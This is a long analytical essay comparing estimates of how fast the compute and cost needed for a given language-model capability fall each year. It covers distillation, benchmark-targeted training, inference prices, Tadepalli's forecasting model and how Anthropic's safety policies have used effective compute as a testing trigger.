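Whether to exclude distilled models depends on what the estimate is for. The Rosetta Stone researchers excluded them from their main analysis because they wanted to relate a model's capability to the compute used in its final training run. Scher calls excluding them unprincipled for catch-up progress, since developers will normally use existing models to help train new ones. That seems right for developers with access to a suitable teacher model, but companies can withdraw access, as Anthropic reportedly did with OpenAI's employees.

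Including distilled models lowered the Rosetta Stone estimate only slightly, from about 6× to 5×. This is only weak evidence that distillation doesn't matter, because developers often don't disclose it. The researchers suggest, for example, that OpenAI may have partly distilled o3, one of its most capable models at the time, from GPT-4.5.

Training aimed at benchmarks also makes progress look faster. Scher's index includes tasks in which models use software tools over many steps, and almost nobody was training models for that two years earlier. An old model may do badly partly because its developers weren't preparing it for these tasks. Scher thinks this is acceptable when measuring how little compute someone needs to match today's models on the tasks people care about today, but it overstates the improvement in general ability.

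The Rosetta Stone researchers looked for this effect by comparing benchmarks for which AI companies had published results with benchmarks for which they hadn't. Models came out 0.12 higher on the published ones. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with a k of 0.168 it is as large as the gain from doubling training compute. The test would also miss training that improved scores on both kinds of benchmark without making models more useful.

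Leaving out closed models whose compute is unknown could bias the estimate in either direction. OpenAI's o1 would have been the first model in Grok 3's tier. If it used less compute than Grok 3, the line for that tier should start lower and be less steep. But the most efficient recent models may also be missing, and including them would make the lines steeper.

Scher's data also mostly leave out post-training compute. He believes it was under 10% of pretraining compute for the vast majority of these models, and if so, the omission hardly matters. It would matter more for models like Grok 4, which used a lot. Suppose the first model to reach a given score used almost no post-training compute, and a model that reached it a year later used as much for post-training as for pretraining. A measured fall of 16× would then be a fall of 8× in total training compute.

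### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind and one of the Rosetta Stone researchers, challenged Scher's result after Scher posted it online. Shah thought the result depended on two models, Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1. Many people believe their developers used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily look far more efficient by comparison. Shah expected the rate to fall to about what earlier studies had found if Scher removed the two models.

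Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted mean fell from 57× to 44×, and the median stayed at 16×. The levels of 30, 35 and 40, which neither model affected, still gave 16× to 26×. Shah accepted that he had been wrong, but pointed out that the drop was large for removing just two models. He suspected that most of it came from Grok 3.

Shah also objected that a method can't be reliable if its results range from 1.15× to 19,400×, even among models with well-established compute. Scher replied that he wasn't confident in any particular number, which was why his own interval ran from 2× to 200×. He had previously believed in 3× a year, a figure based only on pretraining, and most of his results were higher. Shah agreed that 3× was too low for catch-up progress, but he would still prefer one estimate for catching up with Grok or Llama and another for GPT, Claude or Gemini, because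 a combined number describes neither.

By the end they had both made forecasts about the same model. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on September 29, 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and scored 65.9 on the index. They each predicted the least training compute that would reach a score of 65 a year later:

| | Central forecast | Implied fall | 80% interval for the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 20× | 2–200× |
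| Shah | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 13× | 4–63× |

Shah said he was relying partly on Scher's data, so this isn't independent support. He also expected a forecast for this target to overstate what he would call catch-up algorithmic progress. The deadline passed in September 2026, but the outcome may do little to show which forecast was better, because the intervals overlap almost entirely. A fair comparison also needs the same version of the index, and Scher expected its makeup to change.

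### Better data or better algorithms

If the compute needed really falls by 10× a year or more, it isn't clear what is improving so quickly. Epoch AI's Anson Ho points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so 10× a year would make the newer model's methods a million times as efficient. The two designs don't look different enough to explain that. Scale-dependent innovations may explain part of the gap, or most of the gain may have come from data.

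Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of this progress comes from better training data. He observes that Qwen3 has nearly the same network design and training setup as Llama 2 but performs vastly better, and attributes almost all of the difference to data. Llama 2 trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 trained on more text, including large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions much closer to what benchmarks test. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 would do better than Qwen3 on obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody measures performance on them.

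Millidge also points to companies' spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply AI companies with labelled data, each had revenue of around $1 billion. Developers pay doctors and other experts to write questions with worked answers, and they build copies of popular websites for models to practise on. This spending doesn't show how much compute the data saves, though, and Millidge says he has no detailed evidence. He thinks new methods, including reinforcement learning and the Muon optimizer, had begun to contribute more by 2025.

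To settle the question, he proposed training model designs from 2022 and 2025 on data from each year, with the same compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a similar experiment, and its gains over six years of 12.0× from data and 3.7× from model design support him. But changing both together improved efficiency by only about 15×, or 1.57× a year, rather than the 44× expected from multiplying the two gains.

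The experiment also shows how much the value of data depends on the test. Models trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, scored much worse than models trained on an older and much smaller set of web pages, probably because the benchmarks were mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. Small models may also benefit more from careful filtering than large ones, which have the capacity to learn from poorer text and would otherwise have to repeat the good text many times. A comparison of small models also doesn't measure the benefit of design changes that keep very large training runs from failing.

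None of this covers synthetic data, expert-written examples or practice environments, which Millidge considers central to recent progress. The evidence that data mattered more than model design is fairly good for small-scale pretraining up to 2025. But the experiment found less than 2×, so it doesn't explain a catch-up rate of 16× a year. Ho thinks better data is probably a stronger explanation for recent gains than scale dependence, because models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He isn't sure the figures fit this explanation, though, because some studies still found very fast progress when researchers tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data.

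### Whether yearly gains multiply

Multiplying yearly gains together, as most forecasts do, can be misleading if the gains apply to different tasks. Suppose developers cut the compute needed for school mathematics tenfold one year, for programming the next year and for using software tools the year after. Multiplying these gains gives 1,000×, although no task needs 1,000 times less compute than before.

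Some improvements clearly accumulate. Transformers still beat LSTMs, and the Chinchilla correction still saves compute, at much larger scales than the ones where researchers discovered them. Others, such as data filtering, may stop helping as scale grows, and practice questions for one benchmark may not help with the next. A comparison in the paper that introduced Mamba, another network design, suggests that six years of changes to the transformer cut the compute needed by only about 5× on the same data, or 1.3× a year.

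Scher's results partly address the objection, because each line follows a single score on one index. At a score of 20, the compute needed fell 9× a year for 28 months, or about 150× in total. But two models can reach 20 by doing well on different parts of the index, and most of his lines for higher scores cover less than a year, so they can't show whether a rate of 16× or 60× would continue for several years on the same tasks.

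### A survey of the estimates

Ho collected the main estimates for Epoch AI in early 2026. The ones based on published language models are:

| Data and method | Fall in compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of language models, 2012–2023, regression | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| METR's time horizon, with a fitted effect of compute | 3× | 2–40× |
| Rosetta Stone scale, k from model families | 6× | 2–50× |
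| Rosetta Stone scale, record-low compute | 10× | 2–400× |
| Rosetta Stone scale, regression on compute and date | 20× | 7–40× |
| Artificial Analysis index, record-low compute | 16× | 2–200× (around Scher's guess of 20×) |

Ho gives an overall range of about 1.1× to 300× a year, although one of the ranges in his table reaches 400×. Researchers who use these numbers can therefore assume very different rates of progress. *The Closing Window* cites 3× to 60× a year, while Tadepalli pools estimates that are all close to 3×.

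Nearly all the rows are open to Whitfill's objection, and they also share data. Three use the same Rosetta Stone scores, and several rely on Epoch AI's compute estimates. None fully captures post-training, because companies publish little about the compute it uses.

Ho also gives a simpler comparison. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (2025) used about as much training compute as GPT-3 (2020) but scored much higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. He uses the relationship between compute and MMLU scores in other GPT models to estimate progress of 2–5× a year. This estimate doesn't depend on who set a record in which month, but it rests on one pair of models, and OpenAI may have distilled the newer one from a larger model.

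Ho guesses that the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score falls 10× a year, though he says his guess might change from day to day. His 80% interval is 2× to 50× a year, which compounds to a 4-fold to 2,500-fold reduction over two years.

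## Prices and the compute spent when a model is used

All the estimates so far count the compute used to train a model and leave out inference compute, which is spent each time someone uses the model. This omission mattered less when models answered immediately. But since OpenAI introduced o1 in 2024, developers have been training reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Such a model can often score higher by writing more, so developers can now raise a model's score by using more of either kind of compute. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

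### Trading training compute for inference compute

Take two made-up models with the same benchmark score. Model A has 100 billion parameters and answers in 500 tokens. Model B has 20 billion parameters and writes 10,000 tokens per answer. Both trained on 10 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token for training and 2 for inference, the totals are:

| FLOP used | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
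| Training | 6 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| One answer | 10^14 | 4 × 10^14 |
| Training plus 1 billion answers | 6.1 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| Training plus 16 billion answers | 7.6 × 10^24 | 7.6 × 10^24 |
| Training plus 100 billion answers | 1.6 × 10^25 | 4.1 × 10^25 |

Model B is 5 times as efficient as model A in training, but A is 4 times as efficient per answer. Which model uses less compute overall depends on how many questions people ask. If B came out a year after A, a study of training compute would record progress of 5× a year, and a law that counts only training compute would treat B as the smaller model.

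Developers can also make the opposite trade, using more compute in training so that each answer takes less. They can train a small model on far more text than the Chinchilla proportions recommend, or distil it from a larger one. Tadepalli cites a 2023 estimate by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson that cutting inference compute tenfold this way takes roughly 10 to 100 times as much training compute.

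### The gain from early reasoning models

In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, which OpenAI probably built from GPT-4o. They fitted an S-shaped curve of benchmark score against pretraining compute for OpenAI's GPT models and read off the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, they estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much pretraining compute.

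Ho and Berg repeated this on two sets of competition mathematics problems, MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, and with other pairs of models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gains ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central estimate of around 10×. They think this is plausibly larger than the gain from the transformer, at least on these benchmarks. That seems doubtful because Ho's earlier study attributes a 60× gain to the transformer, although that figure is for loss, not benchmark scores.

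The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than the models they came from, but they use much more compute when they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes 2–3 times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet even with extended thinking turned off, and turning it on multiplies that by another 10–20. A saving of about 10× in hypothetical training compute therefore comes with output roughly 20 to 60 times as long.

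Ho and Berg split the gain by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. Reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally, so a 10× gain would mean a little over 3× from each. The part they credit to training isn't purely a training gain, because it also reflects those 2–3 times as many tokens.

The pairings are partly guesswork. OpenAI may have built the reasoning model o3 from GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet may differ from its predecessor in more than reasoning training. Ho and Berg couldn't fit curves for Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok because they had too few models. DeepSeek's case is also circular, because the company partly distilled DeepSeek-V3 from an early version of R1, the reasoning model it later built on V3. OpenAI's pretraining methods improved as its compute grew, so the fitted curve attributes too much of the improvement in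 scores to compute. It therefore underestimates how much compute pretraining alone would need to reach o1's score, which probably biases the estimated gain downward.

The gain also varies by task. For the same version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the gain was four times as large on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. About a tenth of the benchmarks Ho and Berg checked showed essentially no improvement, and there was barely any on a creative-writing test or on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photograph was taken. Reasoning training works best on questions with checkable answers, and benchmarks mostly consist of these, so the average over benchmarks probably overstates the gain across tasks in general.

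The 9× figure is reasonable as a narrow measure of the gain between one pair of models on one test. But it has to come with the number of tokens the model could use, because the same model tends to show a larger gain when it can use more. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes goes a little far in putting reasoning among the changes that aren't really quantifiable as efficiency.

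### What a price contains

Companies publish very little about inference compute, but they do publish prices. The price of a completed task is roughly

price = tokens × FLOP per token × cost per FLOP × markup

Better methods lower the first two terms. The third falls when chips get cheaper or code uses them more fully. Competition lowers the fourth, which is below 1 if a company sells at a loss.

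Another team at Epoch AI found that the price per token at a fixed benchmark score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Tadepalli points out that these declines also reflect hardware, pricing decisions and the conversion of training compute into cheaper inference, so they are much too fast to use as estimates of efficiency gains.

Prices can also differ widely between models of similar ability. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) compared 26 models on a cybersecurity task. The ten best scored between 0.66 and 0.74, but the cost of running the test on them ranged from $2 for GLM-5.3-flash to $50 for Claude Opus 5, and GLM-5.3-flash scored higher.

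Average spending per token is no better as a measure, because buyers switch models. Fortune (2026) reported in September that US businesses were paying 68 cents per million tokens, down from $1.15 in March, according to the spending platform Ramp. Frontier models' share of use also fell, from about 53% in early August to 45% in September, so some of the drop in price probably came from people buying weaker models.

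### Removing hardware and competition

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to isolate the part of the price decline that comes from better methods. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest listed price at the time, taken from archived web pages between April 2024 and November 2025. This gives the cost of running the whole benchmark, so a model with cheap tokens gets no credit if it uses many more of them. They then fitted

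ln(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(s / (1 − s)) + β₂ × t

where s is the score and t is time in years. At a fixed score, the cost falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) a year.

Their main sample, which they call the price-performance frontier, leaves out any model that scored worse and cost more than an earlier one. To remove the effect of competition, they looked separately at open-weight models, which anyone can download and host. Hosts can't charge much more than the chips cost, since a rival could offer the same model for less. Finally, they divided the result by the yearly improvement in hardware.

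| Yearly fall in cost at a fixed score | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All models on the frontier | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| Open models on the frontier | 4.6× | 4.7× |
| The same, after removing hardware | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| All open models | 1.2× | 2.7× |
| The same, after removing hardware | 0.85× | 1.9× |

Their headline estimate of about 3× a year comes from the third row. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the price fell 4.7× across all frontier models, but the 90% interval runs from 0.7× to 32×, so the price may have risen. They had too few open models to take this analysis further.

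Gundlach and colleagues seem to make a small error in their hardware adjustment. They divide by 1.43, as if costs fell 30% a year, but their source estimates that performance per dollar rises 30% a year, which would mean dividing by 1.3. Dividing by 1.3 would raise the two estimates to about 3.5× and 3.6×, a small change compared with the estimates' 90% intervals, which run from about 1.5× to 7×.

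Restricting the sample to the frontier matters much more. With all open models included, the GPQA estimate after the hardware adjustment is 0.85×, which would mean that methods got slightly worse. The researchers reasonably reply that buyers choose the cheapest model that is good enough, and that developers of other models may have been aiming for speed or for abilities these tests don't cover. But choosing only the best deals also favors models that happen to suit the benchmark, much as Scher's record-setters did. About 3× a year is a fair estimate for the best deals on two tests, but the evidence that inference in general improved that fast is weaker.

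How fast prices fall also depends on the level of performance. The price fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest band of GPQA scores and by a factor of 1.7 a year for the lowest.

Meanwhile, the cost of running the record-holding model on the three benchmarks rose 3× to 18× per year, because each new record took more tokens or a bigger model. When Gundlach and colleagues held cost constant, frontier GPQA scores improved about half as fast. Holding cost constant made much less difference on the other two benchmarks.

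### Price per token and price per task

If the price per token halves but a new model uses four times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much. The cost of running an agent, which works through many steps on its own, is hard to predict even for one model on one kind of task. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that token use on coding tasks varied widely between problems and between runs, and that using more tokens didn't improve the success rate.

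Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, measured the price per token at constant quality with a method that statistical agencies use for computers. He fitted a scale of capability to 4,605 benchmark scores and then estimated how listed prices changed at a given level of capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price fell by about 40% a year, or a factor of 1.7 (95% interval 1.1 to 2.4). The prices of individual models fell by only 7% a year over the same period, because companies seldom cut the price of an existing model and instead release a better one at a similar price.

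This is far slower than 5–10× a year. One reason is that Zhu averages over everything on sale, while the threshold studies follow the cheapest option. That can't be the whole explanation, because the lowest price among models above the January 2025 median capability fell only 1.6× a year, and the lowest price among those above the top-quartile cutoff fell 2.3×. Timing probably matters too, since half the decline in his main index came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered his data, and there was no clear fall in the first seven months of 2026.

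Zhu's result is also sensitive to how far apart the models sit on his scale. When he removed six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the two versions, but one of his estimates dropped from 2.4× to 1.5× a year. Other studies that place models on a combined scale, including the Rosetta Stone one, could have the same problem, and checking that the scale ranks models correctly wouldn't reveal it.

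The first version of Zhu's paper concluded that the price per completed task had stopped falling. He has since withdrawn the claim. The logarithm of the price rises by 0.31 a year in one of his three series, rises by 0.79 in another and falls by 0.48 in the third, and every interval includes zero. The main problem is that he had only one measurement of tokens per task, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to all the earlier months.

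Epoch AI's Emberson and Roodman, whose work Zhu cites, estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of about 13 a year since 2023 for buyers who always choose the cheapest option. Zhu can't test that figure because his task data cover only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's frontier. So far, there is decent evidence that the lowest cost of completing a task has fallen a lot, but no good evidence about the typical cost.

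### How much of the fall comes from distillation

Byrnes accepts the figure of 3× a year for inference but thinks distillation is the main explanation. As the biggest models improve, so do the small ones distilled from them, which reach scores that used to require a large model. He says he wrote the post quickly, and he doesn't test the idea. It fits the price data, where prices fell fastest at the highest scores. Gundlach and colleagues also suggest distillation as a possible reason for that pattern, along with mixture-of-experts designs.

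If Byrnes is right, the falling price of inference depends on somebody continuing to pay for better teacher models. The developer has to recover that cost somewhere, but not necessarily through the price of the small model, and a company that hosts an open model never paid it. A fall of 3× a year in inference cost would then partly result from the growth in frontier training compute, and it might slow if that growth stopped.

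### What the uncertainty costs forecasters

Tadepalli's model of automated AI research shows how much can depend on this rate. In his model, AI progress would keep accelerating by itself, with a fixed number of chips and human researchers, only if two conditions both hold.

The first condition is that efficiency has to rise fast enough. Because ideas get harder to find, each doubling of total research effort has to more than double the research that AI systems can do with the same chips. Otherwise, each round of progress enables less research than the next round requires. The second condition is that AI systems have to become capable enough, fast enough, to shrink the share of research tasks that only people can do. If people must still do a tenth of the tasks, and no task can substitute for another, even unlimited AI labour speeds up research at most tenfold. Automating more tasks without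 improving efficiency isn't enough either, because the same chips then have to do more work.

For the capability condition, Tadepalli combines METR's time horizons with data on how long research-like tasks take people. He estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work that only humans can do. Any value above 1 is fast enough. His baseline is 3.45, but the 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22.

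For efficiency, the baseline is only 1.07. He divides the yearly growth of efficiency by the growth of research staff at leading companies, both in logarithms. Staff grew about 2.4× a year, so efficiency has to improve faster than that, and his estimate is 2.5×. It is a weighted average of four rates:

| Source of the estimate | Gain per year | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Inference prices of open models on GPQA Diamond, after hardware | 3.2× | 1/2 |
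| Pretraining compute for language models | 2.7× | 1/6 |
| Language-model gains that don't depend on scale | 1.1× | 1/6 |
| Training compute for image classifiers | 2.5× | 1/6 |

He then drew all his inputs at random 200,000 times from the ranges he considered plausible. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli stresses that the 49% isn't a probability, because he chose the ranges to span the published evidence. The draws are more useful for showing where the uncertainty comes from. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of it, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%. Progress accelerated indefinitely in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

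The 45% may be too low, because his range for efficiency, about 1.5× to 7.5× a year, excludes many published estimates. Half the average's weight also comes from a figure that covers only frontier models. Replacing that figure, 3.2× in the table, with the 0.85× for all open models lowers the average from 2.5× to about 1.3× a year, far below the 2.4× required. Using Anson Ho's guess of 10× for training compute instead would raise the average to about 4.4×.

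Tadepalli is somewhat reassured that the price estimate is similar to the pretraining estimate. Byrnes thinks the similarity is a coincidence between unrelated processes. His explanation also raises a problem with using the price data to predict what would happen with a fixed stock of chips, which is Tadepalli's question, because the data come from a period when developers were training ever larger models to distil from. Tadepalli acknowledges that compute was growing over the periods he uses, and that his model leaves out the compute needed for experiments.

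He concludes that governments that want to prevent runaway progress could try to slow efficiency gains first, because efficiency is the lower of the two returns in 80% of draws. At his baseline, cutting the efficiency returns by about 6% would be enough, which means holding progress to 2.4× a year instead of 2.5×. But the 90% interval on his most heavily weighted input runs from 1.5× to 6.8×, so a regulator with data like that couldn't tell whether the cap was necessary or whether companies were keeping to it.

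## What AI developers measure and report about themselves

AI companies could answer many of these questions from their own records. They know how much compute each training run used, and they can afford to train large models with and without a given change, which outsiders can do only on a small scale. But they publish very little of this. The public record is mostly an executive's estimate, some rules in safety policies and a few newer measures of how much AI systems contribute to AI research.

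### Compute multipliers

The best-known estimate is in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. He calls improvements "compute multipliers". With a 2× multiplier, a company can spend $5 million to reach a score on coding tasks that used to cost $10 million. This is similar to Davidson and colleagues' compute-equivalent gain, but measured in dollars. Amodei writes that every frontier company regularly finds multipliers, often of about 1.2×, sometimes of about 2× and occasionally of about 10×. One 2× multiplier and four of 1.2× in a year would give just over 4× if their effects multiply, but small experiments suggest they don't always.

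Amodei says his team's 2020 paper put progress at 1.68× a year, which matches Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months for image classifiers. He guesses the rate had risen to about 4× by 2025, but the two numbers may not measure the same things. The older one counts only the operations needed to train a classifier, and Amodei notes that it excludes hardware and efficiency. He also says new hardware has "the same effect" as better methods, so his 4× may include it. If cheaper chips contributed 1.3× a year, everything else would contribute about 3×.

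Amodei's argument depends on the higher rate. He was defending US limits on chip exports to China, and wanted to show that the Chinese company DeepSeek hadn't made a unique breakthrough by training DeepSeek-V3 for a reported $6 million. At 4× a year, he reasons, a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet should have become 3–4 times cheaper to train in the 9–12 months after Anthropic trained Sonnet. He thinks V3 was also worse than Sonnet, perhaps by a factor of 2, so a cost about 8 times lower would be normal. At 1.68× a year, the same calculation gives a cost only about 3 times lower. Amodei says Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars but won't give an exact number. If it cost $30–50 million, V3 was 5–8 times cheaper, which is roughly on trend at 4× a year and well ahead of trend at 1.68×.

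### Whether the 4× counts some gains twice

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes objects that 4× a year compounds to about 16,000× over the seven years or more that Amodei had worked on transformer language models. He finds that implausible for algorithms alone and suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice.

His main example concerns utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run actually achieves. A company has 60% utilisation, then buys more chips. The larger cluster has trouble moving data between them, and utilisation drops to 40%. Engineers then work out how to bring it back to 60%. If the company started with 100 chips and bought another 100, its computing speed would change like this:

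| | Chips | Utilisation | Speed, in fully used chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the purchase | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| After the purchase | 200 | 40% | 80 |
| After the engineers' work | 200 | 60% | 120 |

Over the whole period, speed doubled because the number of chips doubled. But the company might credit its engineers with a 1.5× speedup, and multiplying that by the growth in chips would wrongly give 3×, because it includes the recovery in utilisation but not the earlier drop. Byrnes gives a similar example in which a new chip supports less precise arithmetic, and staff adapt the training code to use it. If costs fall by a factor of 1.3, that gain can be counted under hardware or under algorithms, but not both.

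Commenters replied to Byrnes that Amodei may have meant 4× only as the current rate. Byrnes answers that Amodei must still believe in a total gain of at least 3,000×. That minimum looks too high. If the rate had risen steadily from 1.68× to 4× over seven years, the total would be about 800×, or about 125× after removing 1.3× a year for hardware. Byrnes's own guesses aren't far from that. He allows up to 10× since 2018 for improvements to the learning algorithm beyond the transformer, and perhaps 3–20× for optimizing code for a particular machine, depending on how crude the first version was. Better data would add to these gains.

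One could also reply that the 1.5× gain is real, because the company would have stayed at 40% without the engineers. The figure is therefore the right one for deciding how many engineers to hire. It is wrong only when someone multiplies it by the growth in chips to calculate the growth in effective compute.

Outside estimates also give Amodei's estimate some support. Most studies of published models count the operations in a training run, so better utilisation can't inflate their results, and several find about 3× a year. Epoch AI says this evidence corroborates Amodei's estimate, but the studies' ranges are so wide that almost any figure would fit them.

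Byrnes acknowledges that he has never trained a language model and is still confused about what Amodei meant. A list of Anthropic's multipliers, with the test and scale behind each, would probably settle the question, but it would also show competitors which methods work. Amodei has another reason not to publish one, because he expects AI companies to quickly adopt whatever efficiency gains DeepSeek has revealed.

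### Effective compute as a trigger for safety tests

Some AI developers have used effective compute in their safety policies to decide when to test models. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to testing its models for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It also committed to testing every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. OpenAI and Google DeepMind reportedly set similar triggers in their early policies, at 2× and 6× respectively. These multiples are directly comparable only if the companies used the same tests and the same older methods as a reference.

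Anthropic used "effective compute" to mean roughly how much compute a model would have needed if pretraining and fine-tuning methods had never improved. It planned to estimate this from how capabilities scaled, for example by measuring loss on a test set.

Anthropic combined the trigger with a 6× safety buffer, aiming to design tests that a model would fail at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 60 units of effective compute, so it starts failing the tests at 10. A model at 9.9 units passes, and the next test comes at 39.6, still below 60. If the buffer had been smaller than the 4× testing interval, a model could have become dangerous between two tests.

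These multiples correspond to small differences in loss. On the Chinchilla curve, a fourfold increase in training compute from 10^24 FLOP lowers the loss from about 1.911 to 1.868, and a sixfold increase lowers it to 1.857. A company can measure a difference of 0.01 on a fixed text, but it is much harder to know how much more the model with the lower loss would help someone trying to build a biological weapon.

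After a year, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the 6× buffer. It couldn't confidently predict the size of a buffer with its existing techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal at the time but said that quantitative predictions might become necessary. In October 2024 it dropped the 6× figure and kept the 4× trigger.

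| Version | When Anthropic must reassess | How it compares models |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Every 4× in effective compute, and every three months | Scaling of capabilities, such as loss on a test set |
| 2.2, May 2025 | At 4× in effective compute, or after six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements | Automated tests in areas such as coding and science |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Every three to six months, and sooner for a "significantly more capable" model | No stated multiple |

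Anthropic says it lengthened its testing interval from three months to six because the shorter interval had led teams to test often rather than thoroughly.

The definition had also changed by the time of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), where a K-fold increase in effective compute meant an improvement in a pretrained model equal to training the baseline model with K times as much compute. Anthropic planned to measure this on a weighted mix of datasets related to the dangers it was worried about. This measure is more relevant than loss on general text, but the result depends on the weights. Anthropic called the measurement "an open research question" and said it might replace the metric.

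While Anthropic's policy used effective compute, the company would monitor its next model during pretraining if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place for an existing one, and would pause if the new model matched the existing model's effective compute. If a model was just below a danger threshold, a senior official could limit further training to less than 4× that model's effective compute.

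Effective compute doesn't have to be nearly as accurate for an internal rule as it would for a law. Anthropic compares a new model with a recent one of its own, so it doesn't have to extrapolate over many years or guess a rival's training compute. If it gets the multiple somewhat wrong, it tests a little too early or too late, and its calendar deadline for testing limits any delay. A company facing a legal threshold would also have reason to choose whichever test and baseline kept its model below the threshold.

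Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) drops the 4× trigger. The company now publishes reports on the risks of its models every three to six months, with an extra analysis if it releases a model between reports that it judges significantly more capable. The changelog gives no specific reason for dropping the multiple, but Anthropic's earlier trouble with the 6× buffer is a plausible one.

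### An informal 3× for post-training

The 2025 policy also contains a rare public estimate of progress in post-training. Anthropic wanted to define a "dramatic acceleration" in AI development, so it first estimated how fast effective compute had been growing between 2018 and 2024:

4.2 (training compute) × 2.8 (algorithms) × 3 (post-training) ≈ 35× a year

An acceleration would count as dramatic if two years of such progress happened in one, which is 35², or about 1,000×.

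Anthropic took the first two factors from Epoch AI, and the 2.8× is the language-model estimate by Ho and colleagues. The 3× for post-training is Anthropic's own figure, which it labels an "informal estimate" without further explanation. Elsewhere in the same document, Anthropic says it measures fine-tuning and similar improvements in calendar time because it doesn't yet have a metric for them.

Squaring the total magnifies any error in the 3× guess for post-training. If post-training contributed 2× a year, the threshold would be about 550×, and at 5× it would be about 3,500×. It is also unclear what the 3× refers to, since the gain from post-training varies so much between tasks. Outsiders have little public data to check it against.

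Anthropic's choice of sources gives a reason to doubt that company figures and outside estimates are independent. Epoch AI cites Amodei's guess of 4× as agreeing with its evidence, and Anthropic's policy cites Epoch AI for the rate of algorithmic progress. Amodei may well have based his guess on private data, but the policy doesn't use that guess. Using 4× instead of 2.8× would raise the yearly total to about 50×.

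### Training code, research shares and a doubled pace

Since 2025, Anthropic has put more emphasis on how much its models speed up AI research. In one test, its models try to make a piece of training code run faster. The speedup has reportedly risen from about 3× to about 52× across successive models.

The speedup measures how good a model is at improving the test code, and it depends heavily on how slow that code was to begin with. A training run that already uses 40% of its chips' peak speed can gain at most 2.5× from better utilisation. A much larger speedup requires either a wasteful starting point or a way to do the training with fewer operations. On the NanoGPT speedrun, where contestants had already spent nearly two years removing waste, the best agent METR tested gained only about 1.5%. So a model that makes the test code 52 times as fast won't make Anthropic's next training run 52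 times as cheap. The rise from 3× to 52× is good evidence that the models got better at this kind of work, but it doesn't measure how much the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year.

Anthropic also publishes an index of the share of its AI research that Claude leads. The index measures who does the work, so it can rise without progress speeding up. If Claude took over a quarter of the company's projects and finished them as fast as people would have, the index would rise by 25 percentage points, but the compute needed to train a given model would fall no faster than before. The index could also rise if Anthropic started many small projects that suited Claude.

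The third measure is closer to a rate of progress. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic treats AI research as automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably involve automation. To meet the second condition, aggregate capabilities must improve at double the rate the company would otherwise expect, and at double the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

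In Anthropic's illustrative example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow 3× a year, for a combined 9×, so a doubled pace would be 9², or 81×. The same arithmetic gave about 1,000× in the 2025 policy, which shows how sensitive such a threshold is to the assumed baseline.

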